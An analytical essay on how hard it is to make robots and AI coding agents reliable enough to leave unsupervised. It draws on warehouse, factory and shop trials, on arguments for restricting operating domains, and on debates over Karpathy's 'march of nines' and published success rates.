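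Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in when they do. If the 22 years are running time, each machine handles about 520 packages an hour, and three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4%. Ambi might be able to do better, since a dropped package may cost too little to justify more engineering. But the example shows that a robot can have a very large amount of experience at one job and still have a success rate only slightly above 99%.

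Simulation can produce unlimited attempts, and Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly. It is much less reliable for handling objects, where tiny errors in simulated friction or contact can change whether a glass stays in the gripper. Simulators also tend to leave out what their makers did not think of. Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg described a robot that folded chocolate boxes well until a shipment arrived with badly cut perforations. The cardboard sheets stuck together, and the robot put two on the table at once. He doubts a simulator would have included this.

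The robot learned to separate the sheets because Physical Intelligence also trains robots on their own attempts, with people correcting some of the mistakes. The company turned to this method after finding that more training demonstrations of the same kind no longer improved performance. Springenberg said that 30 to 50 corrections were enough to stop a coffee-making robot from pressing the grounds too hard, but that this did not make it better at folding boxes. He expects more transfer between tasks as the models grow. So far, though, the corrections in his example seem to have fixed one fault rather than taught the robot a general skill of recovery.

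### What the two sides predict

If the data argument is right, each new generation of models should need less data and engineering than the last to cut its failure rate tenfold, even on jobs that nobody prepared it for. The roboticists' argument gives no reason to expect this, because each new job brings its own rare failures for engineers to find.

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) claims that general-purpose models substantially reduce the data and effort needed for new tasks, places and robots. Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and zippers, which it says it had not built into the training data. The model averaged 59% with a single example and no further training, and 83% after ten small updates using five minutes of data for each task.

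Those results are impressive for so little data, but 83% is still less than one nine (90%). They show that a robot can start from a better position, which could mean a lower *k* with the same *b*. They don't measure how much data it takes to go from 99% to 99.9%.

It is also hard to tell which tasks are really new to a model. Physical Intelligence said in April 2026 that its π0.7 model could perform tasks absent from its training data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time on its own and 95% with human guidance. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company considers that quite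 different from the sweet potato task, but concedes that it can hardly be sure which tasks are new with so much varied data.

The companies also have a financial interest in the answer. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors may soon value Physical Intelligence at about $20 billion. In a fair test, outsiders would choose the jobs after training had finished, then record how much data and engineering each generation of models needed to reach success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. If the amount needed fell only for the 90% rate, better models would make demonstrations easier to produce but would not make dependable robots much easier to build.

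## The argument for narrowing the surroundings

Companies that already have robots at work usually change the workplace so that the robots face fewer rare events, rather than wait for a policy that can handle them all. If glare on a shiny label hides the edge of a box, the company can move a lamp, which takes minutes and helps every robot at that station. Teaching the robot to cope with glare might take weeks of collecting examples, followed by testing.

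A system's operating domain is the set of places, objects and conditions that its operator allows. A packing robot's domain might be boxes of up to two kilograms, at one workstation, under electric light. Anything else goes to a person or another machine. Narrowing the domain can raise the success rate even if the policy stays the same.

### How exclusion changes the success rate

Suppose that items of kind *j* make up a share *q*(*j*) of the work, and that the robot fails on a fraction *f*(*j*) of them. Its overall failure rate is

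*R* = *q*(1) · *f*(1) + *q*(2) · *f*(2) + *q*(3) · *f*(3) + …

If the operator withdraws some kinds of item, the new failure rate is the average of the failure rates for the remaining kinds, weighted by each kind's share of the work. Withdrawing a kind lowers the overall rate whenever the robot fails on it more often than average.

The figures below are invented. They describe a warehouse that packs 10,000 items a day.

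| Kind of item | Items a day | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid boxes | 8,000 | 0.05% | 4 |
| Soft bags | 1,500 | 2% | 30 |
| Items in clear wrap | 400 | 9% | 36 |
| Damaged boxes | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All items | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

This robot has a success rate of 99%. A new policy that halved every failure rate would raise it to 99.5%. If the warehouse keeps the old policy and gives the clear-wrapped items and damaged boxes to people, the robot fails on 34 of the remaining 9,500 items, a success rate of 99.64%. If people also handle the soft bags, the robot fails on four of the remaining 8,000 items, a success rate of 99.95%. To reach that rate on all 10,000 items, the policy would have to fail one-twentieth as often as it does now.

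People then have to pack 2,000 items a day, which may take more labor than the failures did. If packing an item by hand takes 30 seconds and dealing with each failure takes five minutes, the failures take 500 minutes of labor a day with no exclusions. Withdrawing only the damaged boxes reduces total labor to 400 minutes. Withdrawing the clear-wrapped items too brings it to 420, and adding the soft bags brings it to 1,020, more than twice the labor needed with no exclusions. Excluding soft bags would save labor only if each failure took more than 25 minutes to fix. The method therefore suits jobs in which failures are expensive, or in which the difficult cases are few and very difficult.

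A person or device also has to recognize the excluded items. If one in ten of them still reaches the robot, the robot succeeds 99.83% of the time instead of 99.95%, so it fails more than three times as often as it would with perfect sorting. A warehouse can avoid both the sorting and the manual handling if it persuades its suppliers to stop using clear wrap.

### How operators keep rare cases out

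Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and then used robots of Kiva's design throughout its warehouses. The robot drives under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a worker at the edge of a fenced area. It finds its position by reading coded stickers on the floor. People normally stay outside the fence, so the robot does not have to predict where someone will step. The stickers allowed Kiva's robots to be deployed more than a decade before camera-based mapping was, in Brooks's judgement, commercially ready.

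iRobot kept the Roomba's job small. Nobody who sees a flat disc on wheels expects it to dust a shelf or climb the stairs, so it easily meets Brooks's requirement that a robot do at least as much as its looks suggest. It also has a handle, Brooks points out, and when it gets into trouble the owner picks it up and moves it. Many owners clear away socks and cables before they start it, so they do part of the work of narrowing its surroundings themselves.

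Factories use standard containers, as well as fixtures that hold a part in a known position. Xiaomi's humanoid had this kind of help when it installed nuts in the company's car factory in March 2026. An automatic feeder supplied the nuts and the robot placed them on positioning fixtures, according to Soha's *Robot hình người Xiaomi tự lắp ráp ô tô điện*. It still failed about one time in ten. The feeder and fixtures made the parts easier to find but not much easier to fit together, because the grooves inside the nuts, differences in the robot's grip and interference from magnetic force all made them hard to line up.

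Driverless taxi companies limit where their cars operate. Waymo's cars carry passengers only in places the company has mapped in detail, and the company can suspend service in severe weather. Mapping prevents some surprises, such as an unusual junction, but other people on the road remain unpredictable. Each new city widens the range of conditions the cars must handle and can bring new causes of failure.

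### A factory line with four nines

The best recent result for a narrow domain comes from Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang. In June 2026, AGIBOT, a Shanghai robot maker, put eight of its G2 humanoids on a testing line there for six days and broadcast their work live. The robots took tablets from a conveyor, slotted them into test machines, and sorted the good from the faulty. Business Today's *17,625 tablets inspected in less than 3 days* reports that, by AGIBOT's count, they completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%. That amounts to six or seven failures in about 64 hours of work.

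Most of the failures seem to have come early. etnet's *【ＡＩ】智元「精靈G2」到龍旗科技工廠直播「上班」，負責平板產線質檢* (2026) gives AGIBOT's figures at the end of the second day as 23,384 operations and a 99.97% success rate, which is about seven failures. If those figures are right, the robots had almost no failures in the last four days.

After a communication fault, one tablet did not move on in time, another landed on top of it, and a person had to separate them. Shanghai Observer's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) attributes the fault to a test machine failing to follow an instruction to close its door, while AGIBOT's project director told etnet that the conveyor had been slow to respond. He said this was friction between two industrial systems, not an error by the robot. A production manager would probably count the stoppage whichever system caused it. The interruption lasted about two minutes, and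 the affected robot switched to other stations while the machine recovered.

AGIBOT and the factory prepared the robots on a side line from December 2025 and moved them to the main line in March. Over the next hundred days or so, the engineers found and fixed about 60 problems, according to Shanghai Observer. Sensor errors occasionally made robots bump into each other, changes in the surroundings threw off their positioning, and mismatched communication protocols lost instructions. In the earlier model of failure causes, the robot whose failures fell off geometrically needed 86 fixes to reach 99.99%, and the one whose failures followed a power law needed 5,000. The Nanchang line looks much more like the first robot, although nobody has said how many faults the engineers fixed before March. This suggests that a narrow domain still has rare failures, but there can be few enough to fix in months.

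The result is less impressive on productivity, as AGIBOT's project director put the robots at 80% to 90% of human efficiency. The six-day trial was also too short to show that they can meet his target of at least a month of operation with a single minor fault that the line can recover from quickly.

### Wider domains in 2026

Galbot, another Chinese robot maker, has deliberately chosen simple jobs. KrASIA's *Galbot’s humanoid robots do the boring stuff, and that’s the point* reports that the company concentrates on moving, picking and placing objects, and that it runs nearly ten unmanned pharmacies in Beijing around the clock. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI (2026) watched one of its robots in a pharmaceutical warehouse take boxes off a shelf one at a time and drop them into a chute for delivery workers. The robot took about 40 seconds per item, or 90 items an hour, though Galbot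 said that newer sites were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up, so the robot could handle only the products it had been trained on.

After the nut station, Xiaomi moved its humanoids to a less orderly job: handling the side covers of car center consoles. These large, flexible panels can lie in various positions in their containers. The robots have to pick them out, turn them the right way and place them in a rack in the order the cars will arrive. On 3 November 2026, Xiaomi released a video of two humanoids doing this over what it presented as an eight-hour shift, and said they had met the workstation's needs for the day.

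Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* reports that the clock in the video reached 8 hours and 5 minutes of accumulated work, with stops for recharging after 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes. Xiaomi did not say how long the stops lasted, so the whole trial may have taken much longer than eight hours. A humanoid dropped a panel, and a third robot, with a humanlike torso on a wheeled base, picked it up. Xiaomi had reported a 90% success rate for sorting panels in July, and Innovation Post notes that it gave no new rate in November. The 98% rate Xiaomi also reported in July was for installing nuts, so it is little evidence of how well the robots sorted panels.

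A convenience store is harder to control than either of these factories, because customers come and go and ask for things. On 2 November, AGIBOT began a 24-hour live broadcast of six G2 robots working in a shop in Shanghai. Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026) describes how people deliberately put obstacles in the robots' way and asked them to tell sugared cola from sugar-free. AGIBOT treated the day as a probation period and passed four of the robots, the ones that greeted customers, fetched goods, made coffee and served hot food.

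The other two failed in ways that a success rate might miss. The restocking robot completed 277 tasks but did not keep up with what customers took from the shelves, according to ITHome's *6 台智元机器人直播在便利店 24 小时打工，4 台成功“转正*. A robot that succeeded at every restocking attempt would have a 100% success rate even while a shelf was empty. The cleaning robot found the trash bin full during the night, left its planned route and rolled out of the shop. AGIBOT says its working rules need adjusting. A person could also have prevented the failure by emptying the bin on time.

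AGIBOT reported 1,730 completed tasks, of which 683, or 39%, were greetings. It did not report the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The trial used the same model of robot as the Nanchang line, and the contrast between the two suggests how much the surroundings matter. But the jobs and the method of counting also differed, so the surroundings may not explain all of the contrast.

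Neither company disclosed how often people had to help. Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) lists human intervention, the number of parts sorted and the success rate for the full shift among the figures missing from Xiaomi's announcement. Qubit notes that AGIBOT did not say how many people had worked to keep the shop's robots running or what maintenance cost. The mean time between interventions is therefore unknown in both cases, and long hours on camera are not a substitute for that figure.

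### What a narrow domain costs

A robot trained for one job setup needs more training when the setup changes. Automation World's *Why the U.S. Risks Falling Behind China in Humanoid Robots* relays an account of Agility Robotics teaching a humanoid its first warehouse job, moving plastic containers to a conveyor. The training took two months, and the robot needed more after a slight change in the process. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robot business, told Shanghai Observer that robots cannot yet look at a job once and know how to do it. His staff and AGIBOT's have to train them for each new setting.

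If a humanoid will do only one job in a tidy place, an ordinary machine may do it better. Wheeled robots are more stable than walking ones on a flat factory floor and use less energy, as Estado de Minas points out. Understanding AI argues that conventional automation has already taken over most of the individual tasks that would justify so much effort. Xiaomi's factory, for example, already uses more than 700 robots, according to Innovation Post. The humanoids there are getting work that those machines leave over, such as handling floppy panels that lie in different positions.

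Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, answered doubts about whether a car factory needs humanoids by saying that a general-purpose humanoid can adapt to many workstations without hardware changes (The Insider, *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании*). That would save money if retraining were cheap. Until it is, the factory pays for a flexible body but makes little use of its flexibility.

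The surroundings also need continual upkeep. Somebody has to replace worn floor stickers, empty the bins and keep unfamiliar packaging off the line. Li says dozens of people work before and after each robot line, and all of them have to wait when it stops. An operator can justify this upkeep when it serves many robots, but a household with one robot gets much less in return.

In a home, nobody can require the children to put toys in standard containers. Estado de Minas reports that Xiaomi has tried its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on more than 50 task sequences in employees' apartments, but gives no success rate. Safety is also harder to ensure in a home. According to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, engineers can limit how tightly a robot grips or how close it comes to a person, but the AI systems that control it do not always behave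 the same way twice.

Narrowing the surroundings works less well on streets because the operator does not control them. A taxi company can choose the city and the weather in which a trip begins, but it cannot prevent a building from catching fire along the route. A Kiva-type robot that meets something unexpected can usually stop where it is without much harm, but a car that stops on a fire hose makes the emergency worse. Operators therefore also need a safe way for a machine to leave its domain, often with help from a person on call.

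### Whether better models make the boundary unnecessary

Generalist and Physical Intelligence want to use better models to make robots work in unprepared places. Hausman told Sequoia Capital that a lack of intelligence has always held robotics back. He said robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago if a person controlled them remotely. Since the hardware was already good enough, he sees little sense in designing a new robot for each job.

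Hausman's example shows that a robot can work in a house without stickers on the floor, but a person was controlling that robot, so it doesn't show that a trained model could do the same work. People deploying robots in factories do not claim that a model can replace the operator yet. Xinrui Bi, who works for AGIBOT, says in the University of Georgia's article that robots cannot run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data". She and Hausman could agree about where the technology should go and still disagree about how much to restrict a robot sold this year.

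Better models may help most by making it easier to change the domain a robot works in. Generalist says its GEN-1 model needs about one hour of robot data to adapt to a new task and reaches 99% success on certain tasks, according to Robotics and Automation News. The company chose those tasks, and 99% is below the 99.99% that AGIBOT reports from Nanchang. But if a pharmacy could prepare its robot for a new product in an hour, keeping a list of permitted products would be much less limiting. The pharmacy could add products every day and still test each one before the robot handled it alone.

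Such a robot's operating domain would grow quickly but never cover everything. To tell whether models were replacing restrictions on the surroundings, an observer could track how many products, layouts and buildings the robot could handle at a fixed success rate of 99.9%. A higher success rate on the same ten products would not settle the question, because tidier shelves could also explain it.

### Brooks's laws of artificial intelligence

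In July 2024, Brooks extended the case for restriction beyond robots when he published three laws of artificial intelligence. The first is that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate how good it must be at related tasks, and their estimates are usually much too high. Someone who saw the robots on the tablet line might assume they could also run a shop. The second law is that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the process whose intelligence makes up for the system's mistakes. A search engine can return several poor results and still be useful because the user picks out the good one.

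Brooks recommends restricting AI systems because of his third law, which concerns the special cases that take decades to fix. "We need to put boxes around our AI systems and products", he writes, because the alternative is brittle systems that could cause economic and perhaps safety upheavals. He adds that the fixes are themselves "AI-complete", which he explained to a reader as roughly meaning that fixing the problem would take a more powerful AI system than the one the fix would produce.

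That last claim is too strong for the cases above. The engineers in Nanchang fixed mismatched protocols and positioning errors with ordinary engineering. Brooks could reply that the factory line was already a restricted setting, and that he meant open settings such as public roads. Even on public roads, some fixes need little intelligence. A car that stops for any large object it cannot identify does not have to understand styrofoam, though it will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

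Software used for everyday work limits the surprises an AI agent can face, though less than a chessboard does. An airline can restrict the tools and accounts its language-model agent can use, and its reservation database has a fixed set of fields. But passengers can describe their problems in any words they like and may ask for something the fare rules don't cover.

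## Whether the lesson carries over to software agents, two positions

Karpathy's march of nines came from driverless cars, but he extends it to production code, the code a company's customers depend on. He told Patel in their October 2025 interview that one mistake in such code can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He said driverless cars can injure people or worse, but in software "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be."

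He exempts vibe coding, his term for telling a model what to build and accepting its code without reading it. He coined the term in a February 2025 post, reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2025), and called the practice "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". An agent that drafts a letter for its user to read might be exempt for the same reason. The dispute is mostly about agents whose work other people rely on.

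### The case that it carries over

Patel mentioned that people often explain the slow progress of driverless cars by the very low failure rate expected of them. By his figure, a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, and a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to match that. But he added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner. A thousand copies working at a person's pace would need about two and a half days, so at that error rate a company running them would face a serious mistake two or three times a week. The company would have little time to repair one fault before the next appeared, but this is not a reason to go back to human programmers, who might make more mistakes doing the same amount of work.

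Software agents also face a wider range of requests than a self-driving car. Karpathy said that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and that general software engineering has "more surface area". If he is right, a coding agent could have a longer tail of rare failures than a self-driving car.

A recent case shows how much work can remain after a program seems finished. Agents converted curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, from the programming language C into another called Rust. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, counted 185,000 lines of C turned into 340,000 lines of Rust. During the roughly three weeks this took, his team made just over 200 bug fixes, about nine a day, and none of the Rust versions has them. He asks whether the Rust versions will keep up. Some of those bugs may not exist in them,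 because Rust rules out certain memory errors, and agents could copy many of the other fixes. But people have maintained curl since the 1990s and still find faults in it every day.

Small error rates also compound over long tasks, as they do for robots. Companies want agents to do longer and longer jobs, so the reliability required at each step keeps rising.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made this case most fully. With their colleague Stephan Rabanser, they argue that reliability lags behind capability and will hold back deployment unless developers work on it separately. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they describe four qualities of a reliable coworker that an average success rate does not measure: getting the same thing right every time, coping with imperfect conditions, admitting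 to being unsure, and making mistakes that others can fix.

Rabanser and colleagues think agents doing high-stakes work without supervision need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach those rates. Like Karpathy, they expect each additional nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before.

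That expectation makes a large difference to forecasts. The researchers note that agents would reach 100% on their reliability measures in three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but they do not think a straight line makes sense. If a hypothetical agent's success rate rose from 80% to 85% last year, a straight line would take it to 100% in three more years. But last year's gain removed a quarter of the failures, and if each later year does the same, the agent will reach only about 94% in that time. The researchers call their findings tentative, and neither they nor Karpathy has shown that the work per nine is constant.

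### What checking costs

Until an agent is reliable enough to leave alone, somebody has to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an agent's version takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the person redoes the failures, each task takes 26 minutes on average. Raising the success rate to 99.99% saves only about six of those minutes, because the person still spends 20 minutes checking. The company can save that time only by trusting the agent enough to stop checking.

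If a check catches every failure, skipping it makes sense when

failure rate × extra loss from an unnoticed failure < cost of a check.

If a check takes 20 minutes and the success rate is 99%, the company should keep checking when an unnoticed failure would cause more than about 33 hours of extra work. At 99.99%, the threshold is about 3,300 hours. A leak of a hundred million people's records would exceed both thresholds, but a bug in a weekend project would not exceed even the lower one. Karpathy's distinction between production code and vibe coding is roughly the same.

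Checking can also take much longer than 20 minutes. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Narayanan and Kapoor say agents have greatly sped up the writing, but people still need to understand the system well enough to do the rest. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They also report that supervising agents leaves Willison mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

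The gap between code and releases is weaker evidence for the march of nines than it looks. Even if its agents never made a mistake, a company would still have to decide what to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that better capabilities alone would not remove this work. Unreliable agents probably account for some of the gap, but the totals for code and releases cannot show how much.

### The case that it does not

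Patel put several objections to Karpathy in the same interview. He argued that much of the decade spent on driverless cars went into robust perception and enough common sense to understand situations like a person waving traffic down the road. Language models already have much of this, so deploying one in a new field might be like taking a working driverless car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

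Karpathy accepted the point about copies and added that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." He expects software to adapt much faster as a result. He was less sure about common sense, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps in what they can do.

The two kinds of work differ in several practical ways, though each difference has limits.

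| | Robots | Software agents | Limits of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Each attempt occupies a machine and takes real time | Developers can run thousands of copies at once | Computing costs money, and practice tasks may leave out what customers do |
| Testing before release | Engineers need a spare production line or an accurate simulator | Developers can replay old requests on a copy of the system | Old requests do not include new kinds of request |
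| Undoing mistakes | A broken item stays broken | Developers can restore earlier code or data | Nobody can take back a leaked record |
| Spreading a fix | Technicians have to replace faulty parts robot by robot | One update reaches every copy | A bad update reaches every copy too |
| Wear | Cables, grippers and sensors age | Code does not wear out | Websites and other programs change around it |
| Work that tolerates errors | Vacuuming a floor, sorting sturdy parcels | Drafts, prototypes, code with good tests | People may put a prototype into regular use |

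Software agents can practise quickly and cheaply, which weakens one of the roboticists' main arguments, that engineers must wait a long time to see a rare failure. One packing robot needs about 3,000 hours to encounter a fault that occurs once in 500,000 tasks. If an agent takes ten minutes per task, 10,000 copies can make 500,000 attempts in a little over eight hours. At 50 cents an attempt, that would cost $250,000, which a large developer could afford for an important product. But the practice tasks have to include the conditions that cause the fault. Brady and colleagues found that new users often expose bugs that a program's own testers missed, and running more copies of the same test would not solve this problem.

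Coding agents also correct many of their own mistakes. An agent can write some code, run it, read the error message and try again, and a failed attempt does little harm if the code is still on a test machine. In an October 2025 reply to the Karpathy interview, Willison agreed that agents able to replace a human employee would not arrive that year, but said that agents good at running tools in a loop were already here. Such agents can be useful even if many attempts fail, provided that error messages and tests reveal the failures.

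In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed with Karpathy more sharply about how long it will take to get agents to work, saying a decade seemed "like an eternity". He thought missing context and trouble with particular tasks, especially operating a computer, were holding agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that developers could solve much of this quickly if they put in the work. He also argued that abilities tend to arrive fast once the groundwork is in place. His comments on the march of nines are about cars. He agreed that cars can always gain more nines, but said Waymo already "works great". He disputes Karpathy's timeline but doesn't settle whether production software needs as many nines as driving does.

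The writer Daniel Miessler accepts Karpathy's account of what language models lack, but in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline* he says people should judge the whole system built around a model and ask whether companies are replacing workers with it. A system can include automatic tests, spending limits and a rule that sends unusual cases to a person. These do the same job as the fixtures and feeders on a factory line, and they could make an unreliable model good enough for a narrow task.

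Many uses don't need very high reliability. Willison recommends vibe coding for experiments and low-stakes prototypes, but warns that a prototype that works well enough often comes under pressure to go into production. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that tools can be less reliable when someone reviews their output. They add that consistency can be a fault, as in a creative writing assistant that produces the same story every time.

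In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said it wrote "pretty much 100%" of his team's code. Cherny's company sells the agent, and the figure does not measure how much of the agent's output his team rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor cite data from open-source developers who agreed to have their sessions recorded. Only 44% of the agents' code ended up in what these developers saved to their projects.

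A factory could not use a robot that spoiled more than half its parts. Developers can accept keeping only 44% of an agent's code because deleting the rest takes almost no effort, although reading it first takes time. In the same recordings, though, vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. The developers discarded a lot of bad code and still kept some with faults they had missed. These figures support both sides of the argument, but they may not be typical because the developers volunteered for the study.

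*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider views, agrees that AI's reliability lags behind its capability. It objects that they use this and similar points to understate how much change AI will bring. An agent that cannot run a bank's systems unattended could still change a great deal of office work.

### How Karpathy's view changed

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said he used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but that "they just don't work" as replacements for an employee or an intern. He listed gaps in their intelligence, their use of computers and their ability to remember what people told them, and guessed that fixing these would take about a decade. He called the guess an intuition based on some 15 years in the field.

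Within about three months, Karpathy went from doing about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete to having agents do 80% of it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In February 2026, in a post reproduced by Willison, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He thought the models had become better at staying on course through long tasks. In 30 minutes, one agent built him a dashboard for analyzing video, solving problems along the way. Three months earlier, the job would have taken him a weekend.

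The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* summarized this as agents having become reliable, but Karpathy's own words were more cautious. "Basically work" could describe a 90% success rate, which is only the first nine by his count. The dashboard was also a personal project, whose owner could see whether it worked and would lose little if it didn't.

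By April 2026, when he spoke at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Karpathy was distinguishing vibe coding from what he called agentic engineering. *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, a set of notes on the talk, describes agentic engineering as using agents while keeping the security and correctness that professional software already had. He said the same model could reorganize 100,000 lines of code yet tell someone to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, so users need to stay "in the loop a little bit". Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, adds that people who delegate code remain responsible for its quality, and that models improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check.

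These statements revise his estimate of what agents can do now, but not his claim about nines. He still wants production software to meet the old standard and still expects people to supervise the agents. But the speed of the change counts against his forecast of a decade. He had based it on his sense of how fast the field moves, and two months later it moved much faster than he expected. Even if every nine takes the same amount of work, that work could take less time than he forecast, particularly if agents begin to do some of it.

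### What the disagreement turns on

Whether the lesson carries over to software agents depends largely on whether anyone notices their failures. A program that crashes gets fixed, but one that exposes customer records may run for months before anyone notices. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are poor at knowing when they are wrong, so a test or a person usually has to catch the error. Software has an advantage over robotics where good tests exist, but it may have no advantage on tasks where wrong answers look correct.

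People also have to be able to undo the failure once they know about it. An airline can cancel a mistaken rebooking if the original seat is still free, but nobody can undo sending a passport number to a stranger. People who think most office work resembles the rebooking will expect agents to spread quickly. Anyone more worried about irreversible mistakes will want agents to be more reliable first.

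Retries and second opinions can make a mediocre agent dependable if its attempts fail independently, but they do little if every copy makes the same mistake. When Karpathy built a small chatbot program, he wrote his own version of a standard component, and the models kept trying to put the standard one back. Another copy asked to check the program might well have approved the change. Mowshowitz has also seen models repeat the same mistakes. But Rabanser and colleagues saw agents fail at tasks they had solved on other attempts, and retries can help with those.

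The remaining disagreement is about how fast measured reliability is rising. Rabanser and colleagues found only modest gains over 18 months of model releases, while Karpathy saw a sudden improvement in his own work. If agents gained a nine every six months, they would go from 90% to 99.99% reliability in a year and a half. If they gained one every five years, it would take fifteen years. Either pace is consistent with Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work.

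## How far demonstrations and published success rates overstate ability

Most of the success rates quoted for robots come from the companies that build them. AGIBOT counted the tasks on its tablet line, Xiaomi counted the nuts its robots handled, and Generalist reports 99% for its GEN-1 model on tasks it chose itself. Any estimate of how quickly robots are becoming more reliable depends on how far such figures can be trusted.

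A success rate from a few attempts may be wrong by chance, and is about as likely to be too low as too high. A rate can also be too high because somebody chose favorable attempts, favorable conditions or a favorable definition of success. Running more trials reduces the error from chance but doesn't correct for those choices.

### What a video can hide

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson announced *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which offered medals for 15 household tasks, such as turning a sock inside out or washing a greasy pan. Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took in his own videos of the tasks.

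These rules guard against common ways to make a robot look better than it is. A cut can hide an engineer putting the sock back within reach. Speeding up the film makes a slow robot look useful. At four times normal speed, a robot that packs 40 items an hour seems to pack 160. When Holson set a harder round of tasks in January 2026, he dropped the ban on sped-up video, joking in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that getting robot companies to comply was impossible.

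Even the original rules let a company keep filming until the robot succeeded. If each attempt takes five minutes, a robot that succeeds only one time in twenty would probably have a success on film in less than four hours.

A live demonstration rules out selected takes, but the audience may still not know whether a person is controlling the robot. In October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks at Tesla's Cybercab unveiling. Elon Musk told the guests, "Optimus is not a canned video. It's not walled off." According to Understanding AI, it is fairly clear that people were operating the robots remotely, apparently because Tesla's software could not tend bar. Remote operation would not make Musk's statement false. The event was good evidence that the hardware could serve drinks, but if people were in control, it was no evidence of what the control policy could do.

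Arranged scenes are harder to spot because the viewer sees the table, the lamp and the sock but cannot tell whether the robot would cope with different ones.

### The Humanoid Olympics

Physical Intelligence responded to Holson's challenge in December 2025 with videos of its robots doing 11 of the 15 tasks. The company had further trained its latest general-purpose model on data for each task, according to its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. The sock task needed about eight hours, or 176 successful examples according to Understanding AI.

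| Event | What the robots did | Where they fell short of Holson's gold-medal task |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Opened a self-closing door with a lever handle and went through it | |
| Laundry | Turned a sock inside out, folded an inside-out T-shirt | Could not hang a dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve |
| Tools | Used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, cleaned a window | Picked the key up from a table instead of taking it from a person |
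| Fingertips | Used a dog-waste bag | Peeled an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbid |
| Wet work | Washed a greasy pan, cleaned peanut butter off the gripper, wiped a counter | |

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the tasks, a measure that counts partly finished work. Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

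Anyone who watched only the films would have seen 11 successes. The average success rate was 52%, so the chance of all 11 tasks succeeding on the first attempt was at most about one in 1,300, and there were almost certainly failures that the films did not show. Physical Intelligence published the average, said the policies were often inconsistent, and added that it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate. An outsider chose the tasks, which makes the result more informative than a film of a task the company picked itself.

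The precision of the 52% depends on the number of attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 62%. With 1,000, the range would narrow to 49–55%.

Neither range covers a change of surroundings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says that "it might not work" with a different table, lighting and sock. He says each step towards handling more variety seems to take ten times as much data, so days of collecting become weeks or months. At that rate, the sock task, which took eight hours of data, would need 80 hours after one such step.

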